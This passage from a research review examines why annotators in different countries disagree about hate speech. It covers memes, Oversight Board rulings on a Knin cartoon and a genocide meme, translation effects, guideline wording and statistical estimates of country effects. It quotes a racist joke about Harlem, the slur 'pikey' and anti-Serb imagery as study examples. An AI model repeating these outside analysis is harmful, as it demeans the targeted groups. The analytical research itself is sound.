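CREHate has similar cases that don't involve translation. The writer of one post suggests that the African National Congress (ANC) should sympathise with people who don't want to be called a terrorist organisation. Lee and colleagues use it as an example of a post that is incomplete without cultural knowledge. The ANC fought apartheid before it governed South Africa, and its opponents called it a terrorist organisation. Readers who don't know this may miss the irony and think the writer is accusing the ANC of terrorism.

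Another post calls the EFF, a left-wing South African party, a terrorist organisation. Majorities in at least four of the five countries labelled the post "non-hate". Although it refers to local politics, outsiders need little background to label it, because the text mentions that the EFF is a party, and parties are not ethnic or religious groups.

In a post about Northern Ireland, the writer tells another user, "You're Irish and you support your pals the Provisional IRA", and names two Australian civilians killed by the group, which fought British rule there. Even readers who had never heard of the IRA could learn from the post that it killed civilians, but annotators in different countries still disagreed about the label. They may have differed on whether the writer was attacking one person's politics or accusing someone of supporting terrorism for being Irish.

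Annotators in each of the four countries that supplied posts answered "I don't know" least often on posts from their own country, which is broader evidence that local knowledge matters.

| Annotators | "I don't know" on posts from their own country | Average on posts from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Britain | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| Singapore | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| South Africa | 4.3% | 7.4% |

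Annotators in each country found posts from their own country easiest, which would not happen if some countries' posts were simply harder for everyone. The differences are only a few percentage points, but they leave out any misreadings that the annotators did not notice.

### A cartoon about Knin

Platforms face the same problem, and two Oversight Board rulings describe in detail how moderators handled it. The board is an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's parent company, and its rulings on individual posts are binding.

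The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, from June 2022, concerned an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. In the video, rats take over a city and persecute its inhabitants until a piper leads the rats away. They disappear inside a tractor, and everyone lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs, but several details identify the rats as Serbs.

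| Detail in the video | What the viewer has to know |
|---|---|
| The city is called Knin | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during Croatia's war of independence, and Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm |
| The piper comes from the village of Čavoglave | The singer of a Croatian band known for an anti-Serb war song comes from there |
| The rats sing about "Momčilo the warlord" | Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest, led Serbian forces in the Second World War |
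| The rats leave in a tractor | Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people use tractors to taunt Serbs |

Users reported the video 397 times, mostly for hate speech. About 40 Croatian-speaking reviewers decided that it did not break Facebook's rules. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed the video, saying at first that it broke the "spirit" of the hate speech rule and later that it broke the letter as well. The board agreed with the removal. It found that the video compared Serbs to vermin and celebrated their expulsion, and that comments on the post showed that viewers had understood the references.

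Croatian-speaking reviewers could easily have understood them too. According to the board, the reviewers thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta had told reviewers to apply the rule as written and not to assess intent. If the board is right, the reviewers gave the answer they thought the rule required, and not because they lacked knowledge or approved of the video. But the board did not report interviewing them, and speaking Croatian doesn't reveal what someone thinks about the war. Some reviewers may have missed a reference or seen the video as acceptable satire.

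Once the history was clear, Meta and the board both knew what the tractor meant, but they still disagreed about whether the video was also a veiled threat. The board thought it was, because the tractor recalled a violent expulsion. Meta argued that supporting an expulsion without violence was not a violent threat, and that the video would need a more obvious link to the violence.

### Two buttons and the Armenian genocide

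Knowing the history made the Knin cartoon seem more hostile, but it made the meme in the Oversight Board's May 2021 decision, *“Two buttons” meme*, seem less hostile. The original meme shows a sweating cartoon character who can't decide which of two buttons to press. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version that replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labeled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

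Someone who takes the words literally sees a denial of genocide beside a justification of it. The two claims are inconsistent, so a reader who knows that the Turkish government rejects the charge of genocide, and that this kind of meme usually exposes a contradiction, can see a joke at the government's expense.

A user in Sri Lanka reported the meme. Two moderators judged that it broke the rules, one under the hate speech rule and the other under a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it and later settled on hate speech as the reason, because the label on the second button described Armenians as terrorists. The company argued that the sweating character could be either condemning or embracing the statements on the two buttons.

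A majority of the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme. They thought the flag, the format and a "thinking face" emoji made it clear that the user was condemning the Turkish government's position. They concluded that removing criticism made in support of Armenians would not protect Armenians. The dissenting minority accepted that satire deserves protection, but thought the user might agree with the meme's statements and should have made the target clear.

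The board members disagreed about how certain a reader must be that a hateful statement is ironic. They had all received the same briefing on the history, so ignorance of the genocide doesn't explain the split. Annotators must also decide how certain to be, but with far less information, since a meme in Multi3Hate comes without the discussion or emoji that surrounded it online.

The board recommended that Facebook let moderators consult its local teams for background and give them enough time to do so. This would help moderators who lack the knowledge to understand a meme, but it would not settle disputes like the one among the board members. It could lead moderators to restore some posts and remove others.

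### Stereotypes that exist in only one country

The other theme is stereotypes about a group rather than historical events. One of Bui and colleagues' informants explained a disagreement by saying that the meme "uses the Asian stereotype", which makes it offensive in the United States, whereas the stereotype is "non-existent in India". An American who knows the stereotype can work out the insult from a small hint that would mean nothing to an Indian who doesn't.

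The word "Asian" may add to the confusion. Americans often use it to mean East Asians, such as Chinese or Japanese people, but the survey data list 94% of the Indian panel as Asian. Indian annotators could therefore fall under the meme's category without being the people its stereotype describes, or ever having heard the stereotype.

CREHate includes the joke "Why did they plant trees in harlem? For free public transit." To understand it, the reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York, and that racists compare Black people to monkeys, which swing through trees. Most annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore and the United States called the joke hate speech, but most in South Africa did not. About 77% of CREHate's South African annotators were Black, so indifference to racism against Black people is an unlikely reason. They may not have understood the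 reference to Harlem. Only five South Africans judged the post, though, and a different five might have judged it differently.

Readers can sometimes recognise an insult without knowing the group it targets. Another post reads, "A pikey calling someone uneducated. The irony is painful." "Pikey" is a British slur for Travellers, a traditionally itinerant minority. Most annotators in Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States called the post hate speech, but most in Australia did not. Some annotators outside Britain may have known the word, and others could have guessed from the sentence that it refers to a kind of person the writer considers stupid. The Harlem joke offers no such clue because its wording doesn't sound contemptuous.

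Annotators who do not know a stereotype may also apply more hate labels, as in the invented meme about German comedy night, where only the Americans recognise the cliché. The effect depends on whether the stereotype makes the meme hostile or makes it seem like a harmless old joke.

### Recognising a stereotype and believing it

People can know a stereotype without believing it. This creates three possibilities for an annotator:

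- **The annotator has never heard the stereotype.** The insult may go unnoticed.
- **The annotator knows it and rejects it.** The insult is easy to see.
- **The annotator knows it and believes it.** The meme may look like a fair comment.

The first two annotators would both say they don't believe the stereotype, so researchers can't distinguish them by surveying beliefs. Researchers would also have to ask what other people in the country say about the group.

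*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) measured annotators' stereotypes by asking 857 American adults how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent they considered a typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, Jews and liberals. The first three ratings formed a warmth score, and the intelligence rating was the competence score. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier, trained annotators disagreed.

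Higher competence ratings were linked to slightly more hate labels, about 3% more per point. That adds up to about 23% from the lowest to the highest rating on the eight-point scale, so someone who would give three hate labels to a group's seven posts at the lowest rating would give 3.7 at the highest. Each extra point also went with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other annotators. Warmth had no significant effect on either result.

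These figures provide little evidence about stereotypes that are unknown in one country, because all the participants lived in the United States and had probably heard the common American stereotypes about most of the groups. The study does show that beliefs can affect labels even among people with similar knowledge, so teaching Indian annotators an American stereotype would not guarantee that they label memes as Americans do.

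A second part of the study comes closer to measuring what a society associates with a group. The researchers used a computer model of which words occur together in English Wikipedia articles to measure how close the word for each group was to 192 words related to competence and 184 related to warmth. "Man" was the group word closest to competence. They compared these scores with 5,535 posts that 18 trained assistants had helped to label.

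The assistants disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups associated with competence or warmth. They gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups associated with competence, while the untrained participants gave more. The researchers suggest that trained annotators don't regard groups such as white people as typical targets of hate. The posts about these groups may also have been milder, since the second part did not use a similar set of posts for each group.

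Researchers could apply this method to Hindi and Mandarin text and look for associations that appear in only one language. But they would still have to ask people in each country whether they had heard the stereotype, because an association in Wikipedia articles is only indirect evidence of what people know.

### How well Chinese participants understood American memes

Bui and colleagues did not test whether their annotators understood the memes. In *MEMEBRIDGE*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured whether Chinese people understood American memes. They asked 100 people in the United States to contribute ten memes each, explain them, and describe how someone from another culture might misunderstand them. Other Americans checked the material and the team removed unsuitable items, leaving 621 memes.

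Sixty-three Chinese participants then took a test, with two people judging each meme. They chose among three explanations: the correct one, the misunderstanding that the American contributor had imagined, and a wrong one written by GPT-4, a language model. They also labelled each meme's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and chose from four emotions: sarcastic, humorous, offensive and motivational.

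| Task | Chinese answers that matched the American ones |
|---|---|
| Explanation | 58.8% |
| Sentiment | 45.0% |
| Emotion | 48.9% |

Random guessing would get 33% of the explanations right. If participants either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 38% of the answers, because 38% plus a third of the remaining 62% is about 59%. Most people can rule out at least one bad explanation, so this is only a rough estimate.

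The Chinese sentiment score should be compared with about 66% rather than 100%, because Americans also disagreed about sentiment. On average, only 66% of the four people who judged a meme chose the most common label. That leaves a gap of about 21 points. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison for the explanations because they did not give Americans the same test. Some wrong answers may be due to confusing questions or to GPT-4's translation of the material into Chinese.

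To check whether a lack of cultural knowledge was the problem, the team had GPT-4o, a later model, sort the memes into 529 that required cultural knowledge and 92 that required only general knowledge. Participants matched the American sentiment less often on the cultural memes (44% against 53%), as expected if they lacked that knowledge. But they chose the right explanation slightly more often (60% against 54%), though this difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cultural barriers are the more likely cause of the misunderstandings, but only the sentiment scores support this.

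The American contributors were not very good at predicting the mistakes. Chinese participants chose the misunderstanding an American had imagined 17% of the time, and GPT-4's wrong explanation 24% of the time. Zhu and colleagues see this as a cultural gap in the other direction. However, the contributors were thinking about people from other cultures in general, not Chinese people specifically, and GPT-4 may have written more convincing wrong answers. The result is still a reason to be careful when someone from one country explains what people in another have misunderstood. Bui and colleagues' bicultural informants were better placed to explain such misunderstandings.

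Even a moderate lack of understanding can change a country's label. Suppose only people who understand a meme can tell that it is hateful, and 38% of Chinese annotators understand it. Only about 29% of random five-person panels would then include at least three annotators who understand it. In the other 71%, the majority would miss the insult and probably vote "non-hate speech", even if everyone who understood the meme objected to it.

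If this happened often in Multi3Hate, the Chinese annotators should have called relatively few memes hateful, but they labelled a higher share hateful than any other country's annotators did. They may have understood these memes better than Zhu and colleagues' participants understood theirs, or they may have seen insults that Americans did not. We can't tell from Zhu and colleagues' data, because only 27 of their 621 memes were labelled offensive and nobody was asked whether a meme was hate speech. A study that asked the same annotators to explain each meme and then label it would show how often a misunderstanding changes the label, and in which direction.

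## Translation errors and unclear labelling tasks

Two of the six themes, language error and annotation ambiguity, cover disagreements that come from the labelling process rather than from the societies the annotators live in. They account for 5.2% and 10.3% of the 97 coded disagreements between the United States and India, or about 15 in total. Translation problems can be hard to tell apart from cultural ones, since a Chinese participant may misunderstand an American meme because they lack cultural knowledge or because the translation is poor.

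### How the team translated the captions

Bui and colleagues had two fluent English speakers check each caption for wordplay and kept only the captions that both judged free of it. They added this step after puns caused unexpected problems and they had to recheck the translations.

Two native speakers of each language, both fluent in English, then corrected Google Translate's drafts. Under their written guide, they had to keep the meaning, context and style of the original and adapt idioms and cultural references where necessary. The grammar could be imperfect, as it often is in memes. A translation failed if it lost the tone, distorted the meaning or got a key name wrong.

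The checkers also had to keep the break between the top and bottom lines at the same point in the joke, if possible. This is harder in languages such as Hindi, which usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so the word that delivers the punchline in English may have to come earlier.

Even after this work, the informants blamed the translation for the disagreement over about five memes. One wrote that the Hindi wording "can be reinterpreted", which suggests that it had a second meaning the English lacked.

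### Why 5.2% is a floor

A team that kept puns or used uncorrected machine translations should expect more errors than Bui and colleagues had. The 5.2% is best seen as a lower bound for datasets of translated memes, not an estimate for memes in general, because people see most memes in their original language.

The figure also includes only errors that an informant noticed in memes that the Indian and American panels labelled differently. If a poor translation led the Indian panel to choose the same label as the American one, nobody asked about that meme. The informants judged only the Hindi captions, so the rate for German, Spanish or Mandarin could be higher or lower.

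Small errors of tone are the easiest to miss. Suppose a meme shows an Indian family at an airport with the invented caption "You brought the whole village again". In English this is mild teasing. Hindi has three common words for "you": *aap* is polite, *tum* is familiar, and *tu* is for close friends, children and people the speaker wants to put down. With *tum*, the caption is still teasing, but with *tu* it can sound contemptuous. Both versions contain the same information, so a checker reading quickly might accept either.

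If 40% of Indian annotators would call the *tum* version hateful and 60% would call the *tu* version hateful, changing that one pronoun raises the chance of a "hate speech" country label, decided by majority in a panel of five, from 32% to 68%.

### Translating the question

The annotators' survey was machine-translated and corrected in the same way as the captions. An imprecise word in the survey could affect the labels for every meme.

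The Hindi term for "hate speech" is a possible example. When Bui and colleagues later gave the task to AI models in Hindi, they used the phrase *ghrinaspad bhashan*. *Ghrinaspad* ordinarily means "loathsome" or "detestable", so the phrase is closer to "disgusting speech" than to speech that expresses hatred of a group. If the survey used the same phrase, some Indian annotators may have chosen it for memes they found disgusting but that attacked nobody. This would help explain why the Indian majority called more memes hateful than the American majority did. The definition at the start of the survey should have limited the problem. An informant explaining one meme at a time would have been unlikely to notice the mistranslation.

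The team's experiments with AI models provide a rough check on the translated captions. If these often meant something different from the English captions, a model should match a country's labels better when given the captions that the country's annotators read than when given the English ones.

| Labels from | GPT-4o reads English captions | GPT-4o reads the country's own language |
|---|---|---|
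| India | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| China | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Mexico | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Germany | 71.7% | 71.3% |

The differences are small, given that the results varied by about two or three percentage points with the wording of the prompt. Small differences are to be expected if most of the translations were faithful. However, GPT-4o may understand Hindi less well than English, which could hide a benefit from reading the Hindi captions.

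### Translating memes before a model judges them

Wang and colleagues used memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish to test how translation affects models. They translated each caption into the other five languages with Google Translate, then asked seven vision-language models to label the results. They left the pictures unchanged, including any text in them. The test imitates a common shortcut in moderation, translating a post before checking it for hate.

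All seven models scored higher on captions in the original language than on translations. The scores are macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives each label equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common label. Wang and colleagues show the drops in heatmaps and give no average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the seven, scored between 0.61 (Bengali) and 0.76 (Arabic) on the original captions with English instructions, so it made many mistakes even without translation. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the drop may be smaller today.

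The team blames loss of meaning in translation. For each language pair in the table, two native speakers rated 50 translated captions on a four-level scale, where 4 was the best.

| Translation | Correct language | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Arabic to English | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Italian to English | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Bengali to English | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Spanish to English | 2.89 | 2.89 |

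Performance also fell on the German memes, whose English translations received perfect ratings, so lost meaning can't be the whole explanation. The German captions were translations from English, so translating them back should not have removed much local meaning. The models may have performed worse because the text in the picture no longer matched the translated caption. If the German caption also appeared in the image, the model received the same joke in two languages.

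Translation errors can add or remove hate labels. One Arabic meme uses a phrase that translates roughly as "You made me hate girls", which Arabic speakers would understand as an exaggerated complaint during a couple's argument. The literal English led a model to label it as hatred of women. Translation from Bengali sometimes removed the sarcasm from hostile memes and made them seem harmless.

These results show that translation can remove clues a model needs, but not how often it would change a person's label. A human reader might recognise the Arabic joke even in clumsy English, while a model may react to "hate" and "girls" appearing together. The method also differs from Multi3Hate's, in which people corrected the translations and the team put the new captions on the pictures.

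To measure the effect on people, researchers could recruit Indians fluent in both languages and randomly give half of them the English memes and half the Hindi ones. The two groups would have the same background, so a consistent difference between their labels would have to come from the language.

### The meme about interviewers

Bui and colleagues illustrate annotation ambiguity with one informant who would have voted "non-hate speech" for both India and the United States, noting that interviewers are not a protected minority. One of the two panels had voted "hate speech", which the informant thought was a mistake rather than the result of a difference between the countries.

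The informant seems to have found the meme quite clear, so "ambiguity" is the coder's interpretation. The coder probably also used the theme for answers that gave no cultural reason. Bui and colleagues say it may reflect annotation noise or individual annotators' preferences.

At least three different problems could have produced the disagreement over this meme.

| Problem | What may have happened | How to test for it |
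|---|---|---|
| Vague definition | Annotators agreed that the meme mocks interviewers but not on whether a job is an "identity factor" | Add a rule about jobs and see whether the labels converge |
| Ambiguous content | Some thought the meme mocks the interviewer, others the applicant's ethnicity | Ask each annotator whom the meme mocks |
| Careless answer | Someone misread the caption or clicked the wrong button | Show the same person the meme again later |

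The CREHate instructions vaguely defined hate speech as offensive discourse about "inherent characteristics" such as race, religion or gender. But Lee and colleagues' example of hate speech was a post about getting rid of liberals instead of guns. Their list does not include political views, which many people would not call inherent. An annotator who followed the definition and one who followed the example could label similar posts differently without either making a mistake.

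Multi3Hate contains many ambiguous memes because the team deliberately included them. In pre-annotation, two people from the same country labelled each meme. The team then selected the final 300 so that both annotators had chosen "hate speech" for 40% of the memes, both had chosen "non-hate speech" for another 40%, and they had disagreed on the remaining 20%, or about 60 memes.

Only about ten disputed memes were coded as annotation ambiguity. The American and Indian majorities will have agreed on some of the 60, but others may have been coded under cultural themes because the informants were asked for a reason and gave a cultural one, so the 10.3% could easily be too low.

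Memes that are neither clearly hateful nor clearly harmless are also likely to cause the most disagreement. In *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019) analysed five ratings for each of 1,133 social media comments. Raters agreed most about the less hateful comments and least about the moderately hateful ones.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to instruct annotators. Under prescriptive guidelines, everyone applies the interpretation that the dataset's creators chose. If annotators disagree, someone has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so disagreement may be what the researchers want to record.

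For the meme about interviewers, prescriptive guidelines might state that a profession is not a protected group, while descriptive guidelines would have annotators judge whether they personally find the meme hateful. Large platforms use the prescriptive approach. Facebook's guide for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, was 300 pages long.

In the team's experiment with 200 tweets and 20 annotators per group, only detailed guidelines made annotators agree more. The difference is clearer after correcting for chance agreement.

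| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The agreement rate was 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The first two groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets, even though the second group had to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech.

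Multi3Hate and CREHate gave annotators a short definition and a few examples, an approach that falls between asking for their own views and having them apply one known rule. Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground because the labels do not reliably reflect either. If an Indian and an American annotator label a meme differently, they may disagree about the meme itself or about what the definition covers.

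Detailed guidelines would probably have brought the American and Indian labels closer together, but this agreement would show that both panels could follow the same rules, not that Americans and Indians feel the same about the memes. Even long guidelines have gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgement. Descriptive guidelines preserve differences of opinion, but researchers can't tell whether an unusual label is an opinion or a mistake.

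### What a definition changes between regions

In the 21-country study, Davani and colleagues tested whether giving participants a definition reduces disagreement between regions. Half the participants read a note that defined extremely offensive language as profanity or "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" that uses hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of what is offensive.

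The F-statistic for regional differences was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, a fall of about 20%. F would be around 1 if the regions did not differ, so the regional differences were large both with and without the definition. The team reports no test of the fall itself, and part of it could be due to chance.

The wording of the note may have limited its effect. People in different countries have different standards for what is "strongly impolite" or "vulgar", so annotators could follow the note and still disagree. The note also described only the top of the five-point scale. A longer guide might have reduced the differences further, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment did not compare regions.

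### Borrowed definitions and national laws

Annotators may also have a definition from their own country in mind. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collects 493 definitions of hate speech from more than 100 cultures, using laws, platform rules, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers. It breaks each definition into components, such as the groups covered, the speaker's intention and the act itself.

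Many of the definitions have the same origin. Platforms publish translations of a single text, and 17 of about 30 research papers borrowed their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. Korre and colleagues argue that borrowing can be a problem when the definition comes from a different culture.

Korre and colleagues' main example is a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, whose creators used a definition of hate speech from an encyclopedia of the American Constitution. Korre and colleagues compared that definition with the laws of three countries where people speak the dialect.

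| Definition | Grounds it names |
|---|---|
| American encyclopedia | Race, colour, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation |
| Israeli law | Race, colour, ethnicity, religion |
| Jordanian law | Race, ethnicity, religion |
| Syrian law | Race |

A tweet insulting gay people falls under the American definition but not under any of the grounds listed in the three laws. A Jordanian annotator who takes hate speech to mean illegal speech might not label the tweet as hate speech, while a colleague who follows the dataset's definition would. The two could disagree even if they found the tweet equally offensive.

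Giving annotators the text of a law would make the standard more explicit, but they would still have to interpret it. In *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, Korre (2025) used the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom to label hate speech that could lead to prosecution, and found that even interpreting a law can be subjective. If annotators applying two countries' laws choose different labels, the laws may differ, or the annotators may have understood them differently.

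Korre and colleagues also asked the language model Llama 3 to label 500 English posts under each of the four definitions in the table. Its labels under Syrian law matched those under Israeli law for 478 posts, but matched those under the American definition for only 350.

The American definition names the most grounds, so human annotators using it would be expected to label the most posts hateful. But Llama 3 called only 55 posts hateful under both the American definition and Israeli law, compared with 190 under both Israeli and Syrian law. This is a reason not to use a model's response to a definition to predict how human annotators would respond.

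### Annotators who decline to answer

Some datasets let annotators decline to label a post they can't make sense of. In CREHate, annotators answered "I don't know" 6.8% of the time in Britain, 6.3% in Australia and Singapore, 5.8% in South Africa and 2.7% in the United States. D3CODE, the dataset behind the 21-country study, offered the answer "I do not understand this message".

| Region in D3CODE | "I do not understand this message" |
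|---|---|
| North America | 6% |
| Oceania | 6% |
| Western Europe | 6% |
| Indian region | 4% |
| Arab countries | 3% |
| Latin America | 3% |
| Sinosphere | 2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% |

Annotators in North America and Oceania were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment, even though all the comments were in English and both regions have many native speakers. Davani and colleagues suggest that the use of English may explain why the rates differ between regions, but it doesn't obviously explain this pattern. People working in a second language may have been reluctant to admit that they didn't understand, especially since they had to report good English to take part. If so, their ratings include more guesses.

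Confidence may matter as well as comprehension. Women chose the answer more often than men (5% against 3%), and people aged 50 or over more often than younger people. There is no obvious reason why women would understand fewer English comments than men, but they may be more willing to say when they are unsure.

The two datasets also differ on Americans, who declined to answer less often than anyone else in CREHate, but whose region had one of the highest rates in D3CODE. Lee and colleagues think the CREHate rate was low because their American annotators were highly experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who may have avoided the option. The instructions encouraged everyone to choose a label and warned that repeated "I don't know" answers could get their work rejected. The rates therefore depend on recruitment and incentives, and can't be compared directly as measures of what annotators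 in each country understand.

In CREHate, posts that divided annotators in the same country tended to get more "I don't know" answers. Posts that everyone called hateful got the fewest, even fewer than those that everyone called harmless. People seem surer when they recognise hate speech than when they rule it out.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Researchers use attention checks to catch careless annotators. In Multi3Hate, each batch of memes included four. One stated which answer to choose, and the other three repeated examples already explained in the instructions. Annotators had to pass the first check and at least two of the others. If each check had three possible answers, someone who clicked at random would pass about 9% of the time. CREHate also had four checks but required annotators to pass them all, so about 1% of random clickers would pass.

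These checks don't catch attentive people who occasionally make mistakes or who would choose a different label on another day. To measure this, researchers have to show the same people the same items twice. The inconsistency rate of about a quarter that Xu and Jurgens cite may not hold for hateful memes, but a simple model shows how such a rate would affect country labels.

Suppose every annotator has a settled view of each meme but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. Two answers from the same person would then differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time, which is close to that rate. The effect on the majority label depends on how divided the panel is:

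- **All five annotators hold the same view.** Mistakes reverse the majority less than 3% of the time.
- **They are divided three to two.** Mistakes reverse the majority about 29% of the time.

If panels in two countries both split three to two in favour of "hate speech", mistakes alone would cause their labels to differ about 42% of the time.

In the model, annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on every meme. Real annotators probably change their answers more often on borderline memes, where they have no settled view, than on clear ones. Asking each national panel to label some of the memes again after a few weeks would show which memes annotators label inconsistently and whether they are less consistent in some countries than in others.

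## How much of the disagreement belongs to the country

If a second American panel labelled the same memes, some of the country labels would change even if American opinion had not. Some conflicts between the United States and India must therefore come from chance in who was on the panel. The informants' explanations suggest that chance plays a small part, since the four themes that Bui and colleagues consider cultural account for 84.6% of the coded disagreements, or about 82 of 97. But a comparison with random groups of annotators puts the country's share much lower, at roughly a third.

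### Subtracting chance

The statistical estimate is a subtraction:

excess disagreement = disagreement between two countries − disagreement expected without a country difference

The American and Indian majorities disagreed on 33% of the memes, while two groups drawn at random from all five countries disagreed on 21%. The difference is 12 percentage points, or 36% of the American-Indian disagreement. Chance typically shifts an agreement rate by about 1.9 points. Allowing two standard deviations either way, the difference is between 8 and 16 points, and the country's share of the disagreement is between 28% and 43%.

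The United States and India are also the most extreme pair. The average pair of countries disagreed on 26% of memes. Five of those percentage points, about a fifth of the total, are excess disagreement. For the United States and Germany, the excess is one point.

### Why the random groups are an imperfect baseline

The groups mix annotators from all five countries, so national differences can make them disagree too. If every annotator in two countries called a meme hateful and every annotator in the other three called it harmless, two panels from the same country would never disagree about it, but two mixed groups of five would disagree more than 40% of the time. Subtracting that disagreement as chance makes the country's share too small.

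A better test would split one country's annotators at random into two panels and count how often their majorities differ. Multi3Hate usually has only five votes per country for each meme, too few for two full panels, but the agreement within each country allows an estimate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of that agreement, was 0.47 in the United States and 0.40 in India. If the share of people who object to each meme follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, two American panels of five would disagree on about 16% of the memes and two Indian panels on about 19%. With their average, 17%, as the baseline, the excess rises to 16 points, nearly half of the 33%.

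The random groups also differ from real panels in how the votes were drawn. Bui and colleagues drew new votes for every meme, but a real annotator labels a whole batch. India's 66 annotators cast at least 1,500 votes, or about 23 each, so one unusually strict person could affect the Indian label on 23 memes. Drawing votes separately doesn't keep each person's votes together, so the random groups vary less than real panels would. The gap between the United States and India is therefore probably less than six standard deviations.

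*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding groups of annotators with distinct views, avoids this problem. It keeps each person's answers together and shuffles the personal details among annotators, so an American's full set of labels may be listed as an Indian's. After many shuffles, it calculates how often the shuffled groups look as distinct as the real ones.

### Why both estimates can be right

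The informants' answers and the subtraction measure different things. Suppose an Indian panel has an 80% chance of calling a certain meme hateful and an American panel has a 40% chance. The two panels would disagree 56% of the time. Two Indian panels would disagree 32% of the time and two American panels 48%, an average of 40%. Subtracting that average from 56% leaves 16 points, so by this method the country accounts for 16/56, or 29%, of the disagreement.

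Whenever the panels disagree about this meme, an informant who says that Indians are more sensitive to it than Americans is right. A coder would put 100% of those disagreements under a cultural theme, although the earlier figure describes the same meme.

In general, when the baseline comes from splitting each country's own annotators, the excess equals the average of

(chance that one country's panel says "hate speech" − chance that the other's does)²

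In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. Squaring makes moderate differences look small, so the excess can be low even when the countries differ somewhat on many memes.

The excess is therefore a minimum. If the estimates above are right, Indian and American panels tend to label at least a third to a half of the disputed memes differently. The informants' figure of 84.6% is compatible with that, but so is 50%. Neither method shows that the differences are all cultural, because translation and recruitment also vary by country.

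### Strict people and strict countries

In the 21-country study of offensive comments, Davani and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
| Differences between regions | 0.7% |

The other 57% must cover differences between the comments themselves and anything the model had no term for.

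Individuals account for 11 times as much variation as countries and regions combined. Averaging the ratings of a five-person panel cuts the individual share to a fifth, from 39.5 to 7.9, but that is still more than double the 3.6 for country and region. If the same proportions held for memes, a panel would need about 11 people before its country affected its overall strictness as much as the chance selection of its members.

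An earlier study found a similar pattern. For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual* (2018), Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues asked crowd workers from 50 countries to score the same social media comments for toxicity. The 18,125 ratings varied between countries by far more than chance would explain, but they varied even more between individual raters. The team concluded that systems for scoring hate should consider the individual user.

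Some of this individual variation may come from differences in how people use rating scales. Yes-or-no labels remove part of that variation, so differences between individuals may account for less of the disagreement in Multi3Hate than in studies that use ratings.

### Equal averages and opposite labels

The 2.9% also measures only whether a country's ratings are higher or lower overall. Two countries can have the same average and still disagree about every item, as in this invented example with ratings from 0 to 4:

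| Joke | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| About a prophet | 3 | 1 |
| About a police shooting | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

A model that compares averages would put the country's share at zero. To capture the disagreement, it needs a country-by-item term, which measures how far a country's rating of one item departs from what its general strictness and the item's general offensiveness would predict:

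rating = overall average + annotator + region + country + item + (country × item) + remainder

Davani and colleagues report no such term, so any variation of this kind is part of the other 57%. They could not have measured it well for countries, because each comment has only about three raters per region, or roughly one per country.

Regions with similar averages do disagree about real comments. Oceania and the Sinosphere had the same average, 0.80, but Davani and colleagues' table of the comments that most divided the regions includes one, blaming feminism for transgender athletes, that most annotators in Oceania called offensive and most in the Sinosphere did not. The majorities in North America and Western Europe also disagreed about it, though the two regions' averages did not differ significantly. Some of these disagreements will be due to chance.

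The regions also disagreed more about some kinds of comment than others. The standard deviation of their majority votes, which is zero when all the regions agree, averaged 0.47 for comments that mention a social group, 0.41 for comments chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and 0.31 for comments chosen for their moral content.

For the United States and India, the excess suggests that differences over particular memes matter more than a difference in general strictness. The Indian majority called 9 percentage points more of the memes hateful. If Indian panels were at least as likely as American ones to object to every meme, the excess could not be larger than those 9 points, because the square of a fraction is never larger than the fraction. The estimates are 12 and 16 points, so Americans are probably more likely than Indians to object to some memes. The margin is small,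 so larger panels could overturn this conclusion.

### Agreement within a country

Using the CREHate labels, *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) found that two Singaporeans agree with each other less often than a Singaporean and an American do. One might expect the opposite if nationality shaped labels strongly.

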